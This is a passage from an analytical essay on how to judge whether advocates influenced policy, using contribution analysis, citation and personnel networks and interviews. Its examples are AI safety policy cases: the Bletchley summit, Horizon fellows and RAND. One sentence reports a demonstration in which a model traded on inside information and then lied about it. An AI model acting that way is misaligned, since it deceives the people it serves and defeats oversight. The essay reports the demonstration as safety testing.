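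*MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy* (Ingran, San Martin and Veillette, 2017) reports as the main finding that MFAN helped bring reform principles into the mainstream of the debate. The evaluators also concluded that members achieved more together than they would have separately, that a focus on effectiveness united a divided field, and that work with Congress built support in both parties. But they noted missed opportunities, particularly over congressional directives and presidential initiatives that restrict how aid is spent.

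That summary comes from the coalition, and it does not answer the three questions about PPD-6 separately. Its claim that members achieved more together is also counterfactual. Nobody observed the same members working separately, so the claim depends on the judgement of the people interviewed, many of whom had reason to think well of the coalition.

### What process tracing adds

An evaluator following Mayne's steps gathers evidence on each link, but the steps don't include a way to decide how much each piece of evidence should count. Befani and Mayne proposed weighing the evidence through process tracing, applying Bayes' rule to one link at a time. Later evaluators developed this into a method called contribution tracing.

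One of Levine's cases shows why this helps. A policymaker told the evaluators that he didn't know about a children's march held to influence him. They judged that it wasn't in his interest to admit being influenced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had a 0.80 chance of denying he knew about the march if it had influenced him and 0.95 if it hadn't. His denial would lower the probability that the march mattered only from 0.50 to 0.46. An evaluator who just sorted testimony into "for" and "against" would probably have given it far more weight.

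Assigning probabilities to the links also shows that a long story can be more likely wrong than right even when each step is plausible. If an evaluator is 80 per cent confident in each of four links, given that the earlier ones held, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The evaluator would do best to spend any remaining time on the least certain link, which is often the one inside the minister's office.

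That is also where evidence is most often missing. Levine described another case in which the team couldn't reach the policymaker and the available sources contradicted one another, so it published its analysis and said it could draw no firm conclusion. Hopkins's team had to soften some findings on a policy change in Germany because a key member of parliament was unavailable during coalition talks after an election.

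### How evaluators use the method

Nielsen and Lemire reviewed 53 publications on contribution analysis, 20 by Mayne and 33 by others in evaluation journals. They found many refinements, including tables for weighing evidence on each link and a tool for comparing rival explanations. Two practitioners with five years' experience, Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, said they couldn't promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. Others merged steps or narrowed the scope to save money. The review also cites a warning that some work is contribution analysis in name only, and proposes quality standards that would make such work easier to spot.

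The review covers what specialists chose to publish in evaluation journals, so everyday practice may well be worse. Hopkins reports that her teams have never carried out all the steps fully or in order. When she asked an audience of evaluators and funders in 2019 whether any of them had, nobody raised a hand. An internal assessment at the World Bank found that its evaluators underused the method or used it inconsistently, and the bank has since published guidance on good practice.

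When an organisation says that a contribution analysis confirmed its influence, readers still need to know which causal links the evaluators tested and which rival explanations they seriously considered.

### Who can claim Bletchley?

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. A week earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute to test such models. The government described the institute as an evolution of the taskforce for which it had promised £100 million in April.

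Several groups outside government can plausibly claim some of the credit. The table lists the evidence each can cite from the public record.

| Group or person | Basis for a claim | Main channel | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Its open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training the largest models | Idea | Its president linked the letter to the summit |
| Center for AI Safety | Its one-sentence statement of 30 May compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | Idea | Sunak quoted it when he announced the Institute |
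| Tony Blair Institute | On 13 June it proposed "Sentinel", a national laboratory for AI safety | Idea | The proposal resembles the Institute |
| Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned of "God-like AI" in April | He chaired the taskforce from June | Person | The government appointed him |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Jade Leung, one of its co-founders, became the Institute's chief technology officer | Person | The government announced her role |
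| ARC Evals and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour | They worked with the taskforce before the summit | Institution | The government named them as partners |

Only the first row contains an open claim of credit for the summit. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told the Guardian in September 2023 that the letter had achieved more than he expected, and he pointed to the coming summit as a sign of political awakening. The other rows list facts that the groups could use to claim credit.

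The three questions about PPD-6 suit this case well: why did Britain hold a summit, why did it concentrate on the most capable models, and why did it set up a permanent body to test them? Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, six days before the proposal for Sentinel and eleven days before Hogarth's appointment, so neither can explain the public decision to hold it. The Blair institute could have argued for a summit in private, but that would be a different claim and would need different evidence.

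The Center for AI Safety's statement came out eight days before the summit announcement, barely early enough to have contributed to it. Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the government's account of that meeting mentioned "existential threats". The government's 2021 AI strategy had also said that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. The statement may have made the worry easier to voice. Sunak's use of it in October is good evidence that it reached Downing Street, but much weaker evidence that he would not have called the summit without it.

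The pause letter came early enough to have influenced all three decisions, but so did the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Two other possible explanations involve no campaign. Sunak wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after it left the European Union, and the companies had their own reasons to want governments to focus on future models. The companies' reasons are only partly separate from AI safety's influence, since some company heads had taken up the field's ideas years before.

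Outsiders have a better case on the third question. When the government announced the taskforce in April, it stressed building British capability and adopting the technology safely. By September the taskforce was recruiting researchers to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Hogarth led the recruiting and probably affected its speed and quality. But the announcement of his appointment had already made safety research a priority, so ministers may have picked him because they had changed course. Leung's work helps explain what the Institute became, but not why the government founded it. The testing groups gave the taskforce expertise that Whitehall lacked, and Apollo showed delegates at the summit how a model could trade on inside information and then lie about it. Sunak had decided to invite those delegates months earlier.

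All six contributions could be real, because they concern different decisions and an outcome can depend on many things. Several groups could even be right to say "it wouldn't have happened without us", although their individual effects would then add up to more than the total effect. But two groups can't both have been the first to propose the Institute, and two rival memos can't each have been the only one that officials read.

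The official account needs the same scepticism as the outsiders' claims. Ministers like to present a policy as their own, and Hopkins notes that some decision-makers are reluctant to credit outsiders. A survey of the officials and advisers who worked on the summit could help check both accounts. For Brookings' *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (2016), researchers asked people involved in a fight over school legislation to rate the influence of advocacy groups, and included an invented organisation as a placebo. Respondents could tell the real groups from the placebo. They also rated groups on the winning side as more effective, which may mean that those groups were better or that victory made them look better. A survey about Bletchley could also include an invented institute, but that would not show whether success had inflated a real group's rating.

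### Friendly evaluators, unmeasured effects and missing failures

Contribution analysis starts from advocates' own account of their success, which makes that account easy to confirm. The Hewlett Foundation supported MFAN for years and commissioned its evaluation, and RK Evaluation & Strategies, one of the evaluators, says the team worked closely with the coalition. Evaluators in that position may find it hard to conclude that the coalition was irrelevant, though this doesn't make their findings wrong. Hopkins adds that by the time evaluators test rival explanations, they are often tired and short of money, and the first draft of the story has begun to look convincing.

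Hopkins's main remedy is to start with the outcome and work backwards. In her example, a country increases its funding for a cause because a second country did so first. The second country was about to host an important political event on the issue, and a grantee had published articles arguing that it should host. The evaluator asks what the foundation did only at the end, which makes it easier to notice causes unrelated to the foundation. She also suggests assigning one team member to challenge colleagues' biases at each meeting. Both ideas are easy to adopt, but neither removes the pressure on an evaluator to please a client whose next contract they need.

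The method also gives little information about the size of a contribution. Kane and colleagues recommend it when the client wants a plausible demonstration of contribution more than proof or quantification. Funders still ask how much a programme contributed, and Mayne worked with Giel Ton and others on scores that rank the importance of different causes. Such scores can show that people who know the case think a programme mattered more than an election did, but if the programme worked only because of the election, the scores can't divide the credit between them.

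The way evaluators group activities matters even more for separating ideas, people and institutions. A reader commenting on Kane and colleagues' article pointed out that six outputs and six outcomes have 36 possible links between them, and therefore 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible combinations of links. Levine replied that her team treats an organisation's briefs, meetings and events as a package and asks what the package contributed. This is a sensible way to keep the work manageable, but if a think tank's package includes a proposal, the expert who wrote it and the money that paid for both, evaluators can find that the package worked without learning which part was needed.

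Failures are harder to find. The method, as Hopkins describes it, begins with an outcome that has already happened, so evaluators mostly study campaigns that won. She notes that the outcome may also be a setback or the absence of change, and the MFAN evaluation did include a failure, a proposed rewrite of the 1961 law on foreign aid that Congress never passed. Evaluators may still keep unflattering findings private because they don't want to damage the cause. Levine writes that her team worded its findings on one campaign to avoid harming future advocacy, and at first chose not to publicise them.

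An advocate can also hide a failure by claiming credit for a different outcome. No laboratory publicly began the pause of at least six months that the Future of Life Institute's letter had called for. Tegmark may be right that the letter helped bring about the summit, but its signatories hadn't asked for that. An organisation that decides afterwards what counts as success has many outcomes to choose from. Its claims would be more convincing if it published its aims beforehand and reported on all of them.

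Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, doubted that any formal method could settle such questions, because politics is erratic. A campaign can fail for a decade and then succeed within weeks because of a scandal or an election, and opponents adapt to whatever worked last time. They called evaluating advocacy a craft that relies on trained judgement, closer to intelligence analysis than to laboratory science. A good evaluator knows which sources exaggerate, consults people on several sides, and judges an organisation by its reputation and its ability to adapt over many years. They advised funders to support a range of efforts and expect many to fail.

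Professional evaluators objected in the comments that their field already offered more than randomised trials and had absorbed many of these insights. The same magazine's *Assessing Advocacy* argued that foundations can usefully rate a campaign against a list of factors that tend to bring success. Teles and Schmitt still seem right about the decisive links, where an evaluator must decide whether to believe an official who says that a memo changed nothing. Befani and Mayne's method also requires judgement, but the evaluator at least has to write it down, so a critic who knows the official better can dispute it.

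## Citation and personnel networks

Contribution analysis depends heavily on what people tell the evaluator. Citations, job histories and grants are easier to trust in one respect, because people usually create these records during ordinary work, before anyone asks who deserves credit. They are also numerous enough to map thousands of documents or researchers at once. Citations mostly trace ideas, while jobs and grants trace people and institutions, so comparing the two kinds of map might reveal cases where one channel of influence was present and another was absent.

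### How a policy-citation database works

Overton, which calls itself the world's largest index of policy documents, went online in 2019. Its software scans each document for text that looks like a reference, picks out the title, source and year, and searches for a match in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. If it finds one, it records a link from the policy document to the paper. It detects references to other policy documents in much the same way, by searching Overton's own index.

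Most policy documents cite no research. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million documents in the index and found a scholarly reference in 7.7 per cent of them. The share was 31.0 per cent for think tanks and 20.9 per cent for intergovernmental organisations, but 4.7 per cent for governments. Law had the lowest share of six broad topic groups.

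Governments may cite little research because they use little, but Murat and colleagues also suggest that officials sometimes consult studies without citing them in the final text. Evidence & Policy Blog's *Does public policy and administration research influence governance?* (2025) adds that official documents prioritize clarity and may rely more on earlier government reports than on academic work. The software also misses some references, since it works best on Western reference styles and has trouble with work that lacks a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give their articles. This limits its use in AI safety, where much of the writing appears as preprints, reports and forum posts.

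Overton also treats think tanks as policy sources. When one think tank in the AI safety field cites a paper by a researcher at another, the database can record a policy citation even if no official has read either document. Measuring influence on government therefore means separating government documents from the rest, which leaves far fewer citations.

Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, compared the index with the results that grant holders report to British funders and with expert ratings of research impact. They concluded that it held enough citations for analysis in some fields, such as health, economics, social care and the environment. Their examples did not include AI. Adie works for Overton.

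### Borrowing without credit, and credit without borrowing

A citation is also an imperfect sign of use. *From Evidence to Impact* (2026) found that guidelines for treating diabetes often contained hidden citations, where the text draws on research without formally referencing it, and token citations, where the text references research without using it. Hidden citations tended to involve research that had made a difference to patients and their carers, while token citations tended to involve research that other scientists cited often. A count of formal references would therefore have missed some of the most useful research and credited some that was prestigious but unused.

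Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, found that influential discoveries are mentioned without a reference more often than they are cited. Once an idea is widely known, scientists often stop citing its source. A successful AI safety idea could disappear from the citation record for the same reason.

Officials can also add a reference after they have made a decision. If a ministry settles its policy in March and publishes a report with forty footnotes in June, the database holds only the June version. An earlier draft would be much better evidence. A paper that appears only in the last draft can't have shaped the March decision unless somebody had already read it without citing it.

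In process tracing, a missing citation is only weak evidence that officials didn't use a paper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials who used a paper had a 0.10 chance of citing it and officials who didn't use it had a 0.02 chance. If the probability of use starts at 0.30, a citation raises it to 0.68, but the lack of one lowers it only to 0.28. Executive Order 14110 refers to statutes and earlier orders but to no research papers, so a citation database can't show where its threshold of 10^26 operations came from.

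### Four routes from research to AI policy

*How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies citation analysis to AI policy, using nearly 10,000 policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. It sorts the routes from research to policy into four pathways, based on whether the influence is direct or indirect and whether there is a "reinforcement effect". Influence is direct when, for example, a ministry cites an article, and indirect when the ministry cites an OECD report that cites the article. Reinforcement presumably occurs when a ministry cites both the article and the report that relied on it.

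Indirect influence was important, and intergovernmental organisations were the main intermediaries. Articles from EU countries mostly informed the EU and intergovernmental organisations, while American articles supported policy at home and abroad. The social sciences contributed heavily across policy areas, and the natural sciences were becoming more important.

The average is about 160 links per document, although Murat and colleagues found a mean of only 1.36 scholarly references per document in Overton as a whole. Some of the difference may come from counting indirect links, and some from long reports with hundreds of references. Either way, a researcher who looked for AI safety papers only in the footnotes of laws would miss most of the ways those papers could have reached the laws.

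The prominence of intermediaries also makes it harder to credit the idea alone. If a ministry adopts a proposal it found in an OECD report, the OECD's reputation may have mattered as much as the argument. The citation chain shows the order of events but not whether the ministry would have taken the same proposal seriously from a preprint. Cao and colleagues also don't isolate AI safety, because their documents cover AI policy in general, including a great deal about jobs, privacy and industrial strategy.

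Citations can reflect personal connections too. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) linked 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations to the people who wrote them. A small group of scientists, many of whom had written papers together, dominated the flow of research to these organisations. They may have written the best papers, but officials may also have known their names, invited them onto panels and then cited the work they brought. If so, the citations are partly evidence of the scientists' personal influence, not just the influence of their ideas.

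### A network of five people

Researchers study such connections by drawing a network, in which the nodes are people or organisations and a tie joins two nodes that share something, such as a paper, an employer or a grant. Suppose Ana and Ben work at a think tank, and Cara manages its grant at a foundation. The foundation also pays the salary of Dev, a fellow in a Senate office that Eve runs. Ana, Ben and Cara all know each other, Cara knows Dev, and Dev knows Eve.

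A person's degree is the number of ties they have. Betweenness is the number of pairs of other people whose shortest connection runs through that person. If a pair has two equally short connections, each counts as half.

| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | None |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | None |
| Cara | 3 | 4 | Ana–Dev, Ana–Eve, Ben–Dev, Ben–Eve |
| Dev | 2 | 3 | Ana–Eve, Ben–Eve, Cara–Eve |
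| Eve | 1 | 0 | None |

Ana and Dev have the same number of connections, but Dev is the only route to Eve. A journalist who saw this map might call him the think tank's way into the Senate.

Now suppose Ana also met Eve at a hearing, but the person who drew the map didn't know. With that tie added, Ana reaches Eve directly, Ben reaches her through Ana, and Cara has two equally short routes. Dev's betweenness drops from 3 to 0.5. He looked indispensable because the map left out one tie, and maps built from public records leave out many. Even a complete map would not show what Dev told Eve or whether she already agreed with him.

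### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is easier to map completely, because every paper lists its authors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used it to compare AI safety with AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as biased decisions. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search followed by a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject. Of these, 9.5 per cent matched keywords from both. The author network includes the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of the selected papers.

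In that network, 83.1 per cent of ties join two people on the same side. This is good evidence that the fields are fairly separate, but it overstates how much of the separation people chose. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so co-authors' labels would tend to match even if they had picked each other at random. Roytburg and Miller test their result by shuffling the labels, which removes this built-in similarity, so the real network would probably have a higher share of same-side ties than the shuffled one even if people had chosen their co-authors at random.

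The labels cause another difficulty. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have shared a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because the joint paper would give at least one of them a record in the other field. Every tie between the fields must therefore involve an author with a mixed record, and such authors make up 51 per cent of the network. The headline figure depends on which field the study assigns them to.

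A few well-connected authors link safety and ethics, mostly because a few prolific people connect almost everyone in the network. The top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, but they still lay on 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels, so only a little of this concentration is specific to the divide. Roytburg and Miller's measure of distance is more persuasive evidence of a divide. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random.

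Authors who don't write together can still share ideas. Roytburg and Miller note that transparency in ethics and interpretability in safety both address the problem of understanding opaque models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, propose building collaboration around such shared problems. A safety concept that spread among ethics researchers with no close co-authors in safety would be a case of an idea spreading without the people behind it. Roytburg and Miller couldn't look for such a case because they left citations out of their network.

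### Fellows, grants and think tanks in Washington

Journalists began reporting on who funded and staffed AI policy work in 2023. That October, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute. Current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees important to AI legislation. Three senators who led on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

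The people and organisations named gave these answers.

| Reported tie | Response |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first Horizon fellows | Its spokesperson said it played no active part in screening, training or placing them |
| Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity in Senate offices | Horizon said it did not direct fellows to particular offices |
| Martin Heinrich's office had an AI fellow | It said the senator decided policy and senior aides supervised the fellow |
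| Todd Young's office had a biosecurity fellow | It said the fellow had limited involvement in AI policy |
| RAND received $15.5 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity | It said strict rules kept funders from influencing its analysis |
| CSET had received $97 million since its launch | It said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations |

No one denied the tie in these replies, and the article doesn't show what any fellow changed. The aide who answered for the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip manufacturing and research. A map of personnel ties would show that fellow the same way as one who had drafted an AI licensing bill.

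The article reported one action in detail. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, saying he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the members to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was not yet final. A dated text with a list of recipients is more useful to a historian than evidence of a dozen shared employers, because the historian can compare the text with what those congressional offices later proposed.

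RAND's part in the executive order is harder to establish. The Washington Examiner quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action expected the following week. This supports the report that RAND staff sent the White House drafts, but "informed" could mean anything from supplying a paragraph to confirming what officials already thought.

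But Sella Nevo, who ran a small centre at RAND, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that his centre had no direct involvement in the order and hadn't known about it, though its work might have influenced some parts indirectly. He noted that the order's provisions on protecting model weights had already appeared in the companies' voluntary commitments, months before his team published its report on the subject. The published report is therefore an unlikely source for them, though Matheny and Alstott, who co-wrote it, could have passed on the same advice earlier.

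Nevo and Matheny could both have been right, because RAND is a large organisation. A map that shows RAND as a single node groups staff at a centre who knew nothing of the order with colleagues who may have helped write it. It also hides disagreement within RAND. Marek Posard, a sociologist there, told VentureBeat that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" to AI policy.

### After the change of administration

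The second Trump administration was a test of which ties would last, and some fellows stayed after the Democrats left. By late 2025 Horizon had placed more fellows in Republican congressional offices than in Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had taken some too. The Washington Examiner found that many fellows received permanent job offers. Two received offers to stay in government, one who had worked on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Nobody seems to have published a full list of where the fellows of 2022 and 2023 went next, so these examples may not be typical.

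The clearest sign of possible influence in this period comes from the office of Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. The office had earlier drafted letters with the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren about Nvidia's dealings with China, but the fellow was already there, so the letters can't show what Banks thought before the fellow came. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and held a range of views on export controls.

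For some people, ties to AI safety became a liability. In 2026 Collin Burns resigned after one week as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. *اضطراب في قيادة الذكاء الاصطناعي يربك رقابة واشنطن على النماذج الأميركية* (Arab48, 2026) linked his departure to his past association with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left within months, and the department gave no reason. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that by September senior administration figures were attacking effective altruism itself. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reported that a White House memo called the movement "globalist and sectarian". Critics quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) saw the attacks as a distraction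 from growing public concern about AI risk.

In a network map, every tie usually counts as a source of influence, but Burns's tie to Anthropic may have helped qualify him for the job and then caused him to lose it.

The administration had its own network, which included several former staff of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who had taken federal posts. One was Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors business influence on government, tracked the network in a database, which Common Dreams' *Who Are the Biggest AI Villains?* described in July 2026. These connections fit the administration's early policy of light regulation, but they didn't determine what it did next.

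In June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing the government to review powerful AI models before their release. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*, senior officials had become worried about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which were good at finding security flaws in software. David Sacks persuaded Trump to delay the order. The final version gave the government access up to 30 days before a release instead of 90. Sacks's time as the White House's AI and crypto czar had ended in March, so a map of current job titles would have left him out.

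AI safety researchers had promoted government review before release for years, and the idea returned here under a president who had revoked Biden's order. Although the earlier staff seem to have been absent, the case doesn't cleanly separate the influence of the idea from that of people and institutions. Anthropic, which has many ties to the field, built the model that alarmed officials, and the testing centre had survived the change of administration. Officials might also have wanted a review even without the earlier proposals, because of evidence that models could break into software.

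### Why a tie is not an effect

People may hold the ideas they later promote before a programme recruits them. Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that described the fellowship as open to people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, people who worry about AI have more reason than others to apply for an AI policy fellowship.

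Offices also choose their experts. Horizon says it doesn't direct fellows to particular offices, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that it steers them towards powerful senators. But the offices' role in choosing makes the fellows' effect harder to measure, because a senator who already plans an AI bill has the most reason to want an AI expert. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that many officials had been working on AI "long before" effective altruists arrived in Washington.

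Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 100 Senate offices host a fellow.

| Office | Hosts a fellow | Of these, introduced an AI bill | No fellow | Of these, introduced an AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already interested in AI | 15 | 9 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Not already interested | 5 | 1 (20%) | 70 | 14 (20%) |
| All | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |

In the bottom row, offices with a fellow were twice as likely to introduce a bill, but only because already interested offices were more likely to take a fellow. Among offices with the same prior interest, having a fellow made no difference.

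In a small field, ties are common whether or not they have any effect. Nevo made this point in his own defence when VentureBeat asked about the many links between RAND's AI security researchers and effective altruism. He said that effective altruists were, until recently, one of the main groups working on the subject, so anyone with long experience of it had probably met them. If 80 per cent of qualified specialists have such links, most of RAND's hires would have them even if RAND ignored links when hiring. If deliberate hiring from the movement would raise the share to 95 per cent, finding that a given researcher has a link favours deliberate hiring by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1.

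I think Nevo's defence works against the charge that a particular hire or report was part of a plan, but it doesn't show that the movement lacked influence. The field was small and closely connected partly because one foundation had paid for so much of it. When a government looked for specialists, it therefore found people whom that foundation had helped to train or employ. That would be influence through an institution, years before anyone wrote a bill.

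People in the same network don't always agree. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board. But in June 2023 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing for AI developers, while Matheny and Alstott at RAND supported it.

Ties between people don't prove that they coordinated. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* argues that a network of effective altruists planned the campaign for slower AI development in the summer of 2026, citing evidence that includes old forum accounts, previous employers, shared funders and a donation to the same political committee. People who had worried about AI for a decade would have left these traces whether they planned the campaign together or each reacted to the same news. Messages arranging the timing would be much stronger evidence.

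### Evidence that could isolate a fellow's effect

A useful map would show when each fellow arrived, when each grant was paid and when the office first took the position in question, because these dates would rule out many claims of influence. If Banks called for tighter chip controls before his fellow arrived, the fellow can't have given him the idea but might still have helped turn it into a bill.

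Interest in AI rose almost everywhere after ChatGPT appeared, so researchers can't tell from dates alone whether a fellow made a difference. They would need to compare each host office with a similar one that had no fellow. Suppose host offices averaged one AI bill or letter in the year before the fellow came and four in the year after, while matched offices went from one to three. Two of the three additional bills or letters would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect of a fellow is one additional bill or letter.

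The best matches would be offices that asked for a Horizon fellow and didn't get one, since they had shown the same interest. Horizon presumably knows which offices those are. Another comparison is with offices that hosted a fellow from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also pay for technical staff in Congress. If both groups became equally active on AI, then having an expert mattered, whichever programme supplied one. If only the Horizon offices took up licensing or export controls, the programme's selection or training would be a more likely explanation.

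Changes in a text can link a fellow to a particular decision. A researcher could compare drafts of a bill from before and after a fellow's arrival and check any new passages against papers from the field. Similarly, if Blumenthal's plan contained unusual provisions from Alstott's licensing proposal, and plans from offices that never received it did not, the proposal probably had some effect. But someone on the committee would have to release the drafts, and congressional offices rarely do.

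Combining citation and personnel data could identify more mixed cases. An agency that cites AI safety research but has no staff or grants from the field might have been influenced by the idea alone, while an office with a fellow but no trace of the field's proposals might have been influenced by the person alone. But both kinds of record show presence much more reliably than absence. Officials use papers they don't cite, and former advisers keep making phone calls, so a researcher would still have to ask the people in those offices what they had read and whom they had spoken to.

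## What policymakers and researchers say influenced them

Officials and researchers can report things that citations and job histories don't record, such as who spoke at a meeting, which draft was under discussion and which proposal everyone dismissed. They can also be sincerely wrong about why they acted. The value of their testimony depends on whom the interviewer asks, the order of the questions, and which documents exist to check the answers.

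### Interviewing the people who took part

Political scientists use the term "elite interviewing" for interviews with anyone who had some part in a decision. The political scientist Oisín Tansey argued in 2007 that random sampling, which pollsters use to generalise to a population, doesn't suit process tracing because it may miss the one official who wrote the clause. Interviewers do better to choose people by role and then ask each one who else took part, until no new names come up.

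For Executive Order 14110, the roles would include White House advisers on AI, the Commerce Department staff who had to run the reporting scheme, the lawyers who checked the statute and the company staff who had to comply. Referrals would lead to people who aren't on any organisation chart, such as an outside expert who emailed a draft. But witnesses tend to name people they know and like. A chain of referrals that begins with a former CSET scholar may never reach a lawyer who thinks the scholars contributed nothing. It therefore helps to start several chains from people who don't know each other.

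Good interviewers ask when things happened before asking what caused them. They might start with "When did you first see the figure 10^26?" because "Did the July paper influence you?" is a leading question, and a polite official may simply agree. They then compare the official's dates with calendars, emails and drafts, which may show that even an honest official has misremembered the order.

People who rejected the advice are often the most useful to interview. An interviewer studying the licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott of RAND sent to congressional staffers would likely start with those whose senators later supported licensing. But the staffers who read it and did nothing could say what the argument lacked, or whether their senator had ever wanted a bill.

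### Why honest witnesses mislead

People's memories shift to fit how things turned out. An official who doubted compute thresholds in the spring of 2023 and defended them that winter may sincerely remember having always liked them. People also distort their testimony more deliberately, to claim credit or out of loyalty. A former adviser looking for consulting work has reason to exaggerate his role, and a minister's aide has reason to say that the minister had the idea first.

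*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* notes that contracts limit what researchers at AI companies can say about their employers, in some cases for life. Someone reading a transcript can't tell whether a researcher kept quiet because of such a contract or had nothing to report.

Testimony is hardest to correct when the witness never noticed the influence. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Similarly, an official who prefers a draft because it arrived first may explain the choice by the draft's merits.

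### Carol Weiss and the study nobody can name

In the 1970s Carol Weiss, a sociologist, and Michael Bucuvalas interviewed 155 people in senior posts at American mental health agencies. Many said research informed their work, but they could seldom connect a particular study with a particular decision. Often they didn't think of themselves as making decisions, because policy built up through memos, budget lines and small approvals.

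Weiss used the word "enlightenment" for the way ideas from many studies slowly change which problems officials notice and which solutions they consider possible. She didn't think the process was always benign, because oversimplified and outdated findings spread the same way as good ones.

Ben Buchanan's recollections fit her description, because he credits research on scaling laws in general and names no source for 10^26. An interviewer who asked him only "which paper?" would conclude that research had little effect on him. A friend, a fellowship or an employer is easier to remember than an article read six years ago, so comparisons based on testimony probably understate the influence of ideas relative to people and institutions.

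But enlightenment can explain too much. If every belief an official shares with AI safety researchers counts as absorbed from them, no evidence could count against their influence. One check is to ask the official how they saw the problem at several dates and compare the answers with speeches and memos from those dates. If an official wrote about data in 2018 and computing power in 2020, the interviewer at least knows to ask about those two years.

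### Four months in the Trump White House

Dean Ball was a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for four months in 2025. He was the main writer of the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published that July. After leaving, he described the work in two long interviews, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* and The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*.

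Ball's office controlled no significant budget and couldn't order an agency to do anything. He told Statecraft that job titles mattered less than he had expected, and that influence came from being someone others wanted in the room because he would say something helpful. This was especially true on AI, which many officials had no settled way of thinking about. He also visited the agencies in person, on a former official's advice.

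Ball had another formal advantage because he "held the pen", so when two agencies wanted conflicting changes, he chose between them. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, along with the others under the same objective, so the plan went through 20 to 40 small negotiations at once. The agencies saw the whole text only at the end.

This power came with the post, which someone else could have held, but what Ball wrote depended on his earlier work. He advised anyone entering a policy job to arrive with ideas "pretty well baked", because there is no time to think once inside, and he said that most of the research behind the plan predated his arrival. An interviewer who asked only about his months in office would therefore miss the period when an outsider had the best chance of changing his mind. In 2024 he was writing a newsletter on AI, criticising California's Senate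 Bill 1047 and attending events such as The Curve, a conference that Open Philanthropy has funded. His attendance doesn't show that anything he heard there influenced the plan.

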